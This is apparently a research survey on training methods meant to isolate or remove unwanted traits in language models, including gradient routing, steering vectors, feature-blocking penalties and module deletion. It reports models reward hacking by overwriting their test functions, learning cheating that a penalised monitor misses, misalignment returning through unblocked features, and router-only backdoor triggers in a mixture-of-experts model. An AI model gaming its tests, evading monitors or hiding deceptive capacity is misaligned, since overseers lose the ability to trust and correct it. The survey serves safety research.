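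All of this favours routing when the monitor has a systematic blind spot, and the team deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail. Penalties can work well when the monitor makes other kinds of error. The forum post *Steering RL Training* describes a programming environment in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the function that tests its answers, and ordinary RL led it to cheat 79% of the time. A penalty based on a monitor that was 90% accurate and made random errors reduced this to an average of 15% over three runs. A penalty based on a linear probe that was only 80% accurate reduced it to 0%.

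### Can a steering vector replace the monitor?

In July 2026, a researcher used the same environment to test whether routing could work without labelled answers. The plan was to average the differences in activations between cheating and honest solutions in a small set of pairs, then use the resulting vector to choose which of two adapters learned from each new answer.

After the deletion, the model cheated on none of the test problems, compared with about 32% after ordinary RL, but this did not show that the vector could detect cheating. A vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well, and even a random direction reduced cheating to 9.4%. To save computing time, the researcher had added ready-made cheating solutions to each batch without adding ready-made honest ones, so any meaningful direction could separate the added solutions from the model's own.

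Once the model had to write all the solutions itself, no vector identified cheating reliably enough to route the updates. The researcher dropped the routing and started the two halves of an adapter from opposite ends of the cheating direction, hoping that each kind of learning would collect in the half that already leaned towards it. Deleting the half that leaned towards cheating reduced the model's cheating rate from 0.529 to 0.195. In a control run with the signs reversed, the rate after deletion was 0.22. The direction therefore seems to have mattered only a little, and much of the improvement may have come from deleting half of what the model had learned.

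### Supplying the trait from outside

Another family of methods supplies the unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the main weights have less reason to learn it. (Others remove the trait's directions during fine-tuning, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does.) A simple equation shows how supplying a trait can work, and how it can overshoot. Let the strength of the trait in the model's answers be w + s, where w comes from the weights and s from the outside source, and let the training data show the trait at strength t. Training adjusts w until w + s = t. When the developer removes the source, the model is left with

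w = t − s.

If s equals t, the weights have learned none of the trait. If s is larger than t, they have learned to counteract it.

In preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, developers extract a "persona vector", a direction in activation space that represents a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They add this vector to the residual stream during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from September 2025, Chen and Arditi trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts too recent to be in its original training data. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to make claims it has no information to support.

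| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Hallucination vector added during training | 79% |
| Hallucination vector subtracted afterwards | 37% |

Both kinds of steering returned hallucination to its original level, but adding the vector during training preserved far more of the new knowledge. Chen and Arditi also added the vector while training on medical data that did not encourage the unwanted traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero, as the equation predicts when s is larger than t.

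The same effect might explain why the 32-billion-parameter GRAFT model refused when told to cheat, while a model that had never trained on cheating complied 30% of the time. The discarded adapter supplied cheating throughout training, so the honest examples may have taught the kept adapter to counteract it, and the kept adapter would have continued to do so after the other was deleted. The GRAFT team did not test this explanation.

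A persona vector can affect more than its intended trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination or sycophancy and tested whether they still refused harmful requests. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard test, after training on the hallucination data.

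| Model | Attacks succeeding without steering | Attacks succeeding with the strongest steering | Hallucination with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering restored refusals much more than it reduced hallucination. Training on the hallucination data had apparently made the models far more willing to comply with harmful requests, and much of steering's effect may have been to prevent this. That would make sense if the steering vector overlapped with a direction for compliance, because the models would then learn less of both hallucination and compliance.

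The change was welcome, but general knowledge scores and the coherence of the answers barely moved, so checking them would not have revealed it. With the sycophancy vector, the effects were smaller and sometimes harmful. The success rate of attacks on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and on another safety test the larger Qwen model complied with 59% of unsafe prompts, up from 42%. Tang and colleagues ran each condition once. They also steered at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which may partly explain why the traits themselves fell so little.

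### An adapter that carries the bad trait

Inoculation prompting also supplies the trait from outside, with an instruction to misbehave. In one company's RL training, it cut the broad misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%, according to work cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). But it works only if a prompt can produce the trait, and it can leave triggers behind. For example, a model trained under an instruction to be malicious and evil may misbehave again when told that it is *not* a malicious, evil assistant.

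Riché and colleagues instead use an adapter to supply the bad trait during training. They train a low-rank adapter on examples of the trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the task. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second. In one of their nine setups, they wanted Qwen2.5-7B to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned, using task data that consisted of reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They had trained the frozen adapter on unrelated conversations rewritten to be misaligned. Their method reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did and preserved about as much of the learned tendency to answer in French.

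One of their tests involved an ability the model lacked. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on French text in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on, so that "le" becomes "sm". No prompt could make the original model write in this cipher, and inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning to. When they trained it with a frozen adapter that already carried the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though its task data contained no ordinary French words.

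The effect depends on what the frozen adapter has learned. A random adapter of the same size did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and one trained on an unrelated trait helped less than one trained on the target trait. The adapter can also learn more than the intended trait. When Riché and colleagues worked with a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, they first had to train a temporary adapter for that skill. Otherwise the inoculation adapter would have learned both instruction-following and sycophancy, and discarding it would have removed both.

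Averaged over the nine setups, the basic method suppressed the bad trait strongly but lost more of the desired one than prompting or preventative steering did. A second version adds a gate, which multiplies each component of the frozen adapter by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. If A and B are the adapter's two matrices, x is the activation and g(x) is the list of multipliers, the gated adapter contributes

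B(g(x) ⊙ Ax),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. This version kept about as much of the desired trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the bad one. A third version gates both adapters, which preserves still more of the desired trait but suppresses less of the bad one. The confidence intervals are wide, and Riché and colleagues say that the size of the improvement over older methods is uncertain.

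The versions that retained more of the desired trait also left more triggers. In three setups where inoculation prompting created triggers, the team found none added by the basic adapter, a few weak ones added by the gated version and several clear ones added by the third version. An automated auditor also searched for prompts that would bring out misalignment in the first two versions, and found none that raised it significantly above the original model's level. Riché and colleagues describe this as weak evidence that the triggers are absent or much rarer.

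*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses such a trigger. It presents misaligned material only under a special quarantine marker in the system prompt, so that the model learns to associate the bad behaviour with the marker. This could be useful for studying the behaviour, but it ties the behaviour to a trigger rather than to a known set of weights, so the behaviour stays in the model and a developer can't remove it by deleting those weights.

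### The evidence on deception

*Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025), the closest direct test on deception, tried to remove it after training from DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model. Kapelko defined deception as giving a false answer when a prompt asks for one, and used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active on deceptive statements than on truthful ones. He deleted up to 50 of these features, retrained the model on deceptive statements, and repeated the cycle ten times. Measured deception dropped after each deletion and recovered during each retraining. The model also got worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from 41.5 to 56.5.

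Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the network and entangled with its language ability, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. Like Lo and colleagues, Kapelko retrained on the task itself, so the recovery doesn't show that anything survived the deletion. The damage to ordinary language appeared mainly during the retraining, so the narrow data may have caused much of it. Kapelko also did not delete random features for comparison. The task was to say something false on request, which is closer to following instructions than to misleading someone.

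Detection results are more encouraging, but they provide little evidence about whether deception can be isolated. In *Rift* (2026), a linear probe trained on lies in one of three subjects (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from truthful answers in the other two. This could mean that deception has a common direction or, as the paper acknowledges, only that the lies shared a template. *Split Personality Training* (2026) isolates honest behaviour instead, by training an auditing persona in an adapter that is off while the main model writes its answer. Training the auditor therefore can't change how the main model behaves, but it also doesn't remove or isolate any deception there.

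An experiment like GRAFT on deception now looks feasible, because *The Point of No Return* provides five environments in which deception arises from incentives and a mechanical rule supplies the labels. The paper also shows a problem with routing whole answers. It samples many continuations from partway through a model's reasoning and measures how many turn out deceptive. Early reasoning can often lead to either an honest or a deceptive answer, and the outcome is settled only later. Routing the whole answer would therefore send some ordinary reasoning to the part of the network the developer intends to delete.

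Routing during fine-tuning would also leave in place whatever the model already knows about deceiving people. GRAFT froze the original weights, and deleting the adapter mostly returned cheating to about the original model's level. Gradient routing's developers had earlier tried to use it to remove existing knowledge by fine-tuning, and failed. Routing during fine-tuning could therefore remove a tendency to deceive that the model picked up in RL, but probably not the ability to deceive. Removing the ability would require routing from the start of training. That would be difficult because a model may learn human psychology simply as part of predicting text, and the same understanding helps it both to explain things to people and to manipulate them. Cloud and colleagues give this overlap as their reason for wanting to try it.

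GRAFT also lets the model misbehave during training, because both adapters are on when it writes its answers. This is harmless in an arithmetic game, but a capable model practising deception might mislead the people running the training.

The labels will probably have systematic gaps as well, because successful deception evades the monitor. Routing could remove the missed deception only through its resemblance to the deception that the monitor catches. This can fail, as it did in one of GRAFT's toy tasks, which rewarded extra words in answers to addition problems. The monitor originally detected about four-fifths of the untrained model's cheating. When the team swapped the words that the monitor could and could not detect, the model still cheated about 60% of the time after the deletion.

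## What happens when training forbids a feature instead of giving it a place?

Forbidding a feature during training can suppress it almost completely for a while, but the behaviour it causes may return if training continues. The clearest example is BLOCK-EM, which penalizes features that cause emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can produce. The penalty removed about 93% of the misalignment in a single pass through the training data. In longer runs the misalignment came back, even though the penalty stayed close to zero. Supporters of gradient routing argue that giving a feature its own place avoids this problem. They are probably right about penalties, but routing removes the pressure to move a feature elsewhere only under certain conditions.

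### Why a penalty moves a function

Take the toy network whose two paths should produce outputs that add up to 1, with a single weight in each path, w₁ and w₂. Suppose that a detector watches path one, and that the developer penalises whatever it finds there:

L = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + k·w₁²

Both terms are squares, so the loss can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. A larger k doesn't change that solution. The network still outputs 1, so its function is unchanged, but the detector on path one now reads zero.

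Penalising both paths would weaken the function itself. With a penalty of k(w₁² + w₂²), each weight settles at 1/(2 + k), so k = 2 halves the output. The developer also has to know about both paths to penalise them. If there are 20 paths and the developer holds 19 at zero, the last one can still supply the whole output after longer training. The error shrinks at a rate proportional to the number of free paths, so holding 10 of the 20 at zero doubles the training time, and holding 19 at zero makes it 20 times as long.

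Routing adds no penalty to the loss, (1 − w₁ − w₂)², which is zero wherever w₁ + w₂ = 1. If every example is labelled and updates only path one, training stops at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, where the gradient is zero.

The toy example is biased against penalties in one respect, because it assumes that the data require the function. The data don't require it in emergent misalignment, where a model can learn to give bad financial advice either by becoming malicious in general or by learning to give bad advice only about money. Blocking the general solution might push training towards the narrow one, which is what the developer wants. But this works only if gradient descent reaches the narrow solution and stays there, rather than finding another way to encode the general one.

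### How BLOCK-EM chooses what to block

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice, which made it misaligned, and compared it with the original model. To read the activations after layer 20 of 32, they used a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features. They chose 20 of those features in three steps:

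1. They averaged each feature's activation over 44 prompts in both models, and kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They steered with each feature in turn, pushing the original model in the direction of the change to see whether it became misaligned, and pushing the misaligned model the other way to see whether it recovered. The push on the original model was 0.7 times the typical length of an activation at that layer. They kept up to 80 features.
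3. For each of these, they found the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and ranked the features by their effect at that strength.

Steering alone would be poor evidence that the model uses a feature, since Wang and Veitch could steer truthfulness by intervening on randomly chosen attention heads. Here a feature also had to change during the harmful fine-tuning to be selected. Both requirements mattered, since penalising 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, reduced it only partly.

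Ustaomeroglu and Qu then started again from the original model and fine-tuned it with an added penalty. Let z be a feature's activation in the model during training and z₀ its activation in a frozen copy of the original, on the same token. If K⁺ is the set of chosen features that had risen with misalignment and K⁻ the set that had fallen, the penalty is the average over answer tokens of

Σ max(0, z − z₀)² over K⁺ + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)² over K⁻.

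The full loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times this penalty. A feature in K⁺ that rises from 2 to 2.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, and one that falls to 1.5 adds nothing. The model can therefore still use these features as much as it did before, because the method penalizes only changes in the harmful direction. Shuffling the features between K⁺ and K⁻ made the method much less effective.

### One pass through the data

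Ordinary fine-tuning on the financial data made 40% of answers misaligned, compared with 0% in the original model. None of the 29 test prompts had been used to choose the features. Setting λ to 1,000 lowered the rate to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. At 100,000, the rate was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

The features chosen from financial advice also worked on other data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the same 20 while fine-tuning on six kinds of bad data, including bad legal and medical advice. With λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The narrow task was to give bad advice, so these results show that the model usually learned to misbehave on one subject without misbehaving on others.

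The number of blocked features mattered more than any single feature. Misalignment dropped sharply when the set grew from 10 features to 13, but blocking only the three added features had a weak effect. Blocking 42 features drawn from several misaligned models worked better still. It reduced misalignment by 95–98% (the paper gives inconsistent figures) and led to higher scores on the narrow task. Very large sets combined with a large λ could destabilise training.

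The penalty at layer 20 trains only the layers up to that point, so the later layers can still work around it. With layers 21 to 32 frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% in these short runs, and incoherence stayed near its usual level even when λ was high.

### How the misalignment came back

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one epoch (one pass through the data), misalignment gradually returned at every penalty strength λ they tried. After two epochs with λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, not far below the 40% after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning.

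They considered three explanations. The features might have changed their meaning during training, so the penalty no longer acted on what it was meant to suppress. The later layers might have learned to produce misalignment without a signal from layer 20. Or the earlier layers might have learned to use directions at layer 20 that the 20 features did not cover.

The researchers' evidence that the features kept their meaning is fairly thin. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, but it could do so even if some features had come to represent something different. The evidence that the later layers didn't cause misalignment to return is stronger. It returned even with layers 21 to 32 frozen. In a model where it had returned, the researchers also replaced the layer-20 activation on every generated token with the original model's. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent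 answers and 2% refusals, although the later layers were left as they were. The harmful signal must therefore have passed through layer 20.

That experiment replaced the whole activation, so it can't show which directions carried the signal. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore repeated their three-step search on the model in which misalignment had returned. They found a new set of features at layer 20 that could still cause and repair misalignment, with an average effect of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. This fits an earlier finding that a small adapter produced emergent misalignment through a vector almost perpendicular to the known direction.

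The blocked features could also have become active on the general prompts where misalignment returned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, which the researchers take as confirmation that these features never reactivated, but it measures them only on the financial answers in the training data.

Blocking more features was the most effective fix in long runs. With a set of 100 that included features from the second search, misalignment was lower at every epoch and penalty strength tested, though it didn't disappear. It is unclear how much the second search contributed, because the set was also five times as large, and in one-epoch tests size had mattered more than where the features came from. Similarly, in the toy network, the function takes longer to return when more paths are held at zero. Freezing the later layers did not prevent misalignment from returning, and a penalty at the final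 layer was much less effective than one at layer 20. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest applying the penalty at several layers or adjusting λ during training.

A developer could also stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that early stopping avoided emergent misalignment completely in most cases and preserved over 90% of performance on the narrow task. It worked when the task was writing insecure code, where misalignment appeared late in training. When the task was giving bad medical advice, misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. Early stopping also doesn't help a developer who needs the long training run.

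### Projecting a concept out during training

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), introduced in 2025, deletes chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the rest of the network has to learn the task without them. It adds no penalty on the concept to the loss. In the toy network, CAFT would amount to ignoring path one's output. The loss would become (1 − w₂)², so path one would receive no gradient and path two would still end up at 1.

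Its developers found the directions with two methods, sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They then read the text that activated each direction most strongly and chose the directions that seemed undesirable, such as those for violence, secrets or illegal activity. They needed only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, not examples of the misbehaviour they wanted to prevent.

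CAFT with principal components reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code 18-fold in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 6-fold in a Mistral model with 24 billion. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote insecure code at the same rate, so less learning does not explain the reduction. The developers' judgement about which directions to delete also mattered, because deleting directions chosen at random or only for their prominence worked less well.

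CAFT's developers also trained models on multiple-choice questions with a misleading shortcut in every example. In one task, the correct pronoun always matched the stereotype for a profession. When they reversed the shortcut at test time, CAFT sometimes raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. It failed when the model had to distinguish questions about subject–verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the developers couldn't isolate a feature for either. They warn that a model might find a way around the deleted directions, or learn another undesirable generalisation that nobody had thought to delete.

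### Blocking only new reliance

Deleting a concept also removes whatever legitimate use the model was making of it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, therefore leave the concept alone and block only new reliance on it. Their method, GRASP, begins with an ordinary fine-tune using low-rank adapters. For the total change ΔW to each weight matrix, they compute the strongest pair of singular vectors: v, the input direction that the change responds to most, and u, the output direction it writes to. They then throw the fine-tuned weights away and train again from the original model, replacing each gradient G with

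G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

This keeps uᵀWv at about its original value, so the model can still use everything it learned along that pair of directions before fine-tuning, but it can't add to it.

GRASP needs no labels, so something else has to ensure that the strongest pair represents the unwanted factor and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make three assumptions. The factor pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, the task spreads its changes over many directions, and the link between the two surprises the original model, so that it produces large gradients. If the average push from the factor has size a, and the average push from the task has size m spread evenly over r directions, they prove that

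|u·u_S| × |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√r) − noise,

where u_S and v_S are the factor's true directions and the noise shrinks as the dataset grows. If a is five times m and the task uses 25 directions, the two cosines multiply to at least 0.92. The guarantee vanishes if the task is simple or the factor unsurprising, and the strongest pair might then be part of the task.

The main test used insecure code and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. The misalignment rates below exclude incoherent answers. Before any fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on 39.9% of the test prompts.

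| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code, as trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient block on a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient block on a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

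The labelled direction came from the difference in average activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Blocking it worked for one epoch and then failed, much as BLOCK-EM did. Under a stricter count that includes incoherent answers, misalignment rose from 1.0% to 9.8%. With GRASP, misalignment stayed at zero for three epochs. Slower learning can't explain this, because by then GRASP had learned the task almost as well as the version in which misalignment returned.

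Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this result to how they found the direction. One plausible reason is that the direction comes from the weight changes training made, computed separately for each of 448 matrices, so blocking it closes the route gradient descent had taken. A slower route could still exist. In the toy network, w₂ still grows to 1 when w₁ is frozen at zero, and three epochs may be too few to reveal a slower route like this.

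The other two tests were less clear-cut. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% and kept the same score for following the training style. A CAFT-like method using GRASP's directions reduced misalignment only to 1.3% but scored higher on style. GRASP kept nearly all of this model's average weight change off the blocked pair of directions. The share along that pair was 0.015, compared with 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning. The remaining misalignment therefore came mostly through other directions, unless it was noise in the judging.

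In the last test, the researchers fine-tuned the same small model on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. The estimated chance of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. The substance score of the model's financial answers fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

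*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts that methods of this kind will eventually fail. It argues that if the data require a concept, projecting the concept's direction out of the gradient only leads the model to express it in some other way. Its example is a model trained on maths answers written in pirate speech, which no model can predict well without talking like a pirate. By contrast, learning to write insecure code doesn't require a model to be malicious about history or personal advice, which may be why GRASP has worked so far. The prediction would fully apply to a forbidden feature that improves performance on the training task itself, as cheating does when a flawed test rewards it.

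### Does room remove the incentive to hide?

Training against an activation monitor can teach a model to evade it, so many people in AI safety object to any use of interpretability in training. However, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes this as a normal area of research that could be very useful, but leaves open whether developers should apply it to frontier models.

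In an October 2024 talk, Alex Turner, who supervised the work on gradient routing by Cloud and colleagues, said that penalising a capability on some data can give a model an incentive to keep the capability but hide it. Gradient routing lets the model learn the capability and controls only where in the network the learning happens. A later proposal on an online forum applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The part of each update that would move the model within a subspace linked to its persona goes into a separate adapter, which the developer can monitor and then discard. The proposal's author argues that the model has no incentive to fool the interpretability tool, because a large enough adapter lets it learn whatever it would otherwise have learned.

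The GRAFT experiments on reward hacking come closest to testing this argument directly. The penalty drove the model to a kind of cheating that the monitor missed. With routing, the model hardly learned any alternatives to the trick that the monitor could detect. The argument predicts this result in this game, where the detectable trick already earned full reward.

Preventative steering and inoculation adapters, which supply a trait from outside during training, rely on the same idea. But in short runs, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM, which forbids features, removed more misalignment across their six domains than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did for the same task performance. The incentive argument concerns sustained pressure, so a fairer test would run all three methods for many epochs.

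Giving two kinds of learning separate subspaces isn't enough either. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a small set of examples of good behaviour to prevent harmful generalisation. One method trained separate adapters for the task and the good behaviour, and kept their subspaces perpendicular. It did so poorly that they left it off their graphs. In the experiment on bad medical advice, one of the two best methods penalised the model for moving its outputs away from the original model's on about 300 good examples. This penalty doesn't target an internal feature, so there is no particular place for the model to avoid, but like every method in the comparison, it traded some task performance for alignment. Azarbal and colleagues suggest trying gradient routing next.

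The proviso about the adapter's size is a limitation. Suppose path one in the toy network can supply at most 0.7. If any unlabelled examples also need the function, path two will learn the remaining 0.3. A reserved part that is too small therefore recreates the pressure to encode the feature elsewhere, even when the loss contains no penalty.

Some routing methods also include penalties, such as the negative α that Cloud and colleagues used on the word "tree". The incentive argument doesn't cover these penalties, because they push against the feature in the weights the developer intends to keep.

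Errors in the detector matter even if nothing pushes the model to exploit them. In a forum discussion of Goodfire's essay, one critic argued that choosing which parts of a gradient to apply is safe only if someone can interpret all the parts correctly, because the selection pressure otherwise goes into the parts nobody understands. The objection is strongest against methods that discard the unwanted part, such as GRASP, because the model still has an error to reduce. It is weaker against routing, where the reserved part of the model reduces that error. But updates the detector misses still reach the main weights, and routing has to rely on absorption to limit the harm.

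Developers' own decisions can bring the pressure back. The forum proposal recommends halting training if the adapter grows too much, repairing the tasks that caused the growth, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. Repairing the tasks is sensible because it removes the reward for bad behaviour. But restarting until the adapter stays small also favours runs in which the behaviour developed outside it. This selection favours the same outcome as a penalty at every step, but much more weakly, because it acts only once per restart.

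Deletion has a similar effect if training continues afterwards. With path one removed, w₁ stays at zero, and further training on data that require the function will raise w₂ to 1, just as the penalty did. A developer who routes cheating into an adapter, deletes the adapter and then resumes training on the same flawed tasks is again forbidding the feature.

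## Does isolation make steering, ablation and auditing more reliable, or only easier to evade?

Isolating knowledge in a known module makes it easier to turn up, turn down or delete. It helps much less with auditing, because an inactive module is good evidence that the model lacks an ability only if nothing else in the network can supply that ability. After a developer deletes the module, others can still restore the knowledge by retraining the model or putting the missing information in a prompt, but knowing where the module was helps them little. Isolating a safeguard is riskier, because an attacker can delete it as easily as a developer can delete dangerous knowledge.

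### Turning a module up and down

Roland and colleagues normally ran GRAM with each subject's module fully on or fully off. To test the settings in between, they multiplied one module's output by a weight t from 0 to 1 and kept the other modules off:

output = core(x) + t·module(x)

They did this for all four subjects in their 800-million-parameter models. As t rose, predictions on the module's own subject improved steadily, from the level of a model without the module to about that of an ordinary model. With the virology module fully on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98, where 1 matches an ordinary model. The ratio for general text stayed at about 1 throughout.

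Such smooth control was not guaranteed, since GRAM was never trained with a module partly on. But this kind of steering doesn't require isolating the knowledge from the start of training. Low-rank adapters trained on top of a finished model behaved the same way and reached 0.95 for virology.

Intermediate settings could suit users who need only partial access to a subject. The test measured only average prediction loss, so it isn't clear what partial access would mean in practice. With the module half on, a model might reproduce every fact less reliably, or reproduce some facts perfectly and others not at all. If the facts it could still reproduce included the dangerous ones, turning the module down would give little protection.

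The steady result for general text could also hide damage to neighbouring subjects. Suppose ordinary biology makes up 2% of the general text, and turning the virology module down raises the loss on biology by 5%. If loss is proportional to training steps to the power −0.1, the compute ratio for biology would be 1.05^(−10), or about 0.61. The average loss over general text would rise by only 0.1%, which gives a ratio of 0.99. Tang and colleagues found a side effect of this kind. Steering against hallucination changed how often models refused harmful requests but barely changed their general scores.

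### What disappears with a module

Roland and colleagues also tested which words become harder to predict when a module is off. They measured the rise in loss on every token of three short sentences, one each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. In the virology sentence, about how a herpes virus stays dormant, the loss rose on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral", but hardly at all on grammar and general vocabulary. Switching the module back on returned the loss on the specialised words to nearly normal.

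The team chose these sentences to illustrate the effect, which looks like precise removal. But the unlearning method MaxEnt produced the same pattern in them, and a little retraining reverses most of what MaxEnt does. We therefore can't tell from the pattern whether knowledge was deleted or suppressed.

After removing biology from a model, Shilov and colleagues checked how broad the removal was, because a few tokens with enormous losses could produce a high average loss while leaving most of the biology untouched. They plotted the loss on every token in the biology test set and found that many had become moderately harder to predict.

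The separation also persists with more modules. Roland and colleagues increased the number of isolated story topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of specialised text the same. Performance on removed topics rose modestly but stayed well below performance on retained ones.

Those networks had modules designed for deletion, whereas in mixture-of-experts models, specialised experts develop without labels. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes how a small component called a router scores the experts for each token, turns the scores into probabilities gᵢ(x) and runs only the few experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is the sum of gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x) over the chosen experts, where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

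*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* tested whether masking a few experts could stop a behaviour in the open model OLMoE-1B-7B. The researchers froze all the experts and fine-tuned only the routers, until a trigger in the input made the model produce a target behaviour about 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't suffer. They then masked the expert in each layer that the trigger had made unusually active. Across eight runs, the rate fell to about 23%, while masking comparable experts had little effect. Most of the reduction came from masking a single expert in layer 2.

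The comparison with other experts is convincing evidence that the behaviour depended on the masked ones, but masking them did not eliminate it. Some of the remaining 23% may be the model's baseline rate of the target behaviour, and the rest must have reached the output through other experts. If the behaviour were dangerous, a developer could not rely on a mask that might fail in nearly one in four cases.

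The experiment also shows that an auditor could inspect the right expert's weights and activity and still be unable to tell whether the model was safe. The harmful fine-tuning changed only the routers, so the expert's weights were identical before and after it. In a model without this fine-tuning, the trigger already activated the same expert but did not produce the behaviour.

### Using a module as an alarm

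Cloud and colleagues propose monitoring isolated modules while a model runs, but they did not test such a monitor. Strong activation in a virology module would suggest that the model is using its knowledge of virology, and the developer could then check whether the user has permission. They also propose monitoring broader abilities, such as a deep understanding of human psychology, which a research assistant might use to win good evaluations at the expense of accuracy.

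An alarm that monitored the virology neurons reserved by Cloud and colleagues would probably go off often on harmless text, because deleting those neurons initially damaged predictions of general text more than predictions of biology text. GRAM's modules also learn from some general text, so they may respond to it too. A developer could set a threshold for the alarm, but would need to test it on many harmless uses of related knowledge.

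A silent module is harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceiving its testers, and that 30% of such models would do it using a second copy of the feature outside the monitored module. Suppose also that the module always activates when the model uses the first copy. Before the test, the probabilities are:

- deception through the module: 14%
- deception through the second copy: 6%
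- no deception: 80%

If the module stays inactive, the auditor can rule out the first possibility, and the chance of deception falls to 6/(6 + 80), or about 7%. Repeating the test won't reduce it further, because a model using the second copy would leave the module inactive every time. To reduce it further, the auditor would have to find out whether there is a second copy.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu had a similar result, in which misalignment returned through other features while the penalty on the original ones stayed near zero. Routing should make second copies less common because it puts less pressure on the model to use other features, but Shilov and colleagues still found that some knowledge leaked into the weights they meant to keep.

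### What an auditor would have to test

The auditor should first delete the module and compare the result with random deletions of the same size. The questions used to test the ability should be chosen carefully, because a model may be able to answer some of them without it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore excluded questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that scores each possible answer separately, so that the model can't compare them.

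The two versions of the test sometimes disagreed. When O'Brien and colleagues tampered with the activations of models trained on filtered data, the models improved on the multiple-choice version but not on the version that scores each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the tampering improved the models' guessing without restoring their knowledge. An auditor using only the multiple-choice version might have concluded that the models still had the knowledge.

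Searching for a second copy means testing everything outside the module. Cloud and colleagues did this in their digit network by training a separate decoder on the half of the code that was supposed to lack certain digits. An auditor could train a similar decoder on a language model's activations with the module switched off. If that decoder failed, it would be weaker evidence that there is no second copy, because a language model is much larger and a more powerful decoder might succeed.

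Shilov and colleagues' leakage measure would also help, but it requires training several ordinary models for comparison. An outside auditor with access to only the finished model couldn't run it, so in practice the developer would have to.

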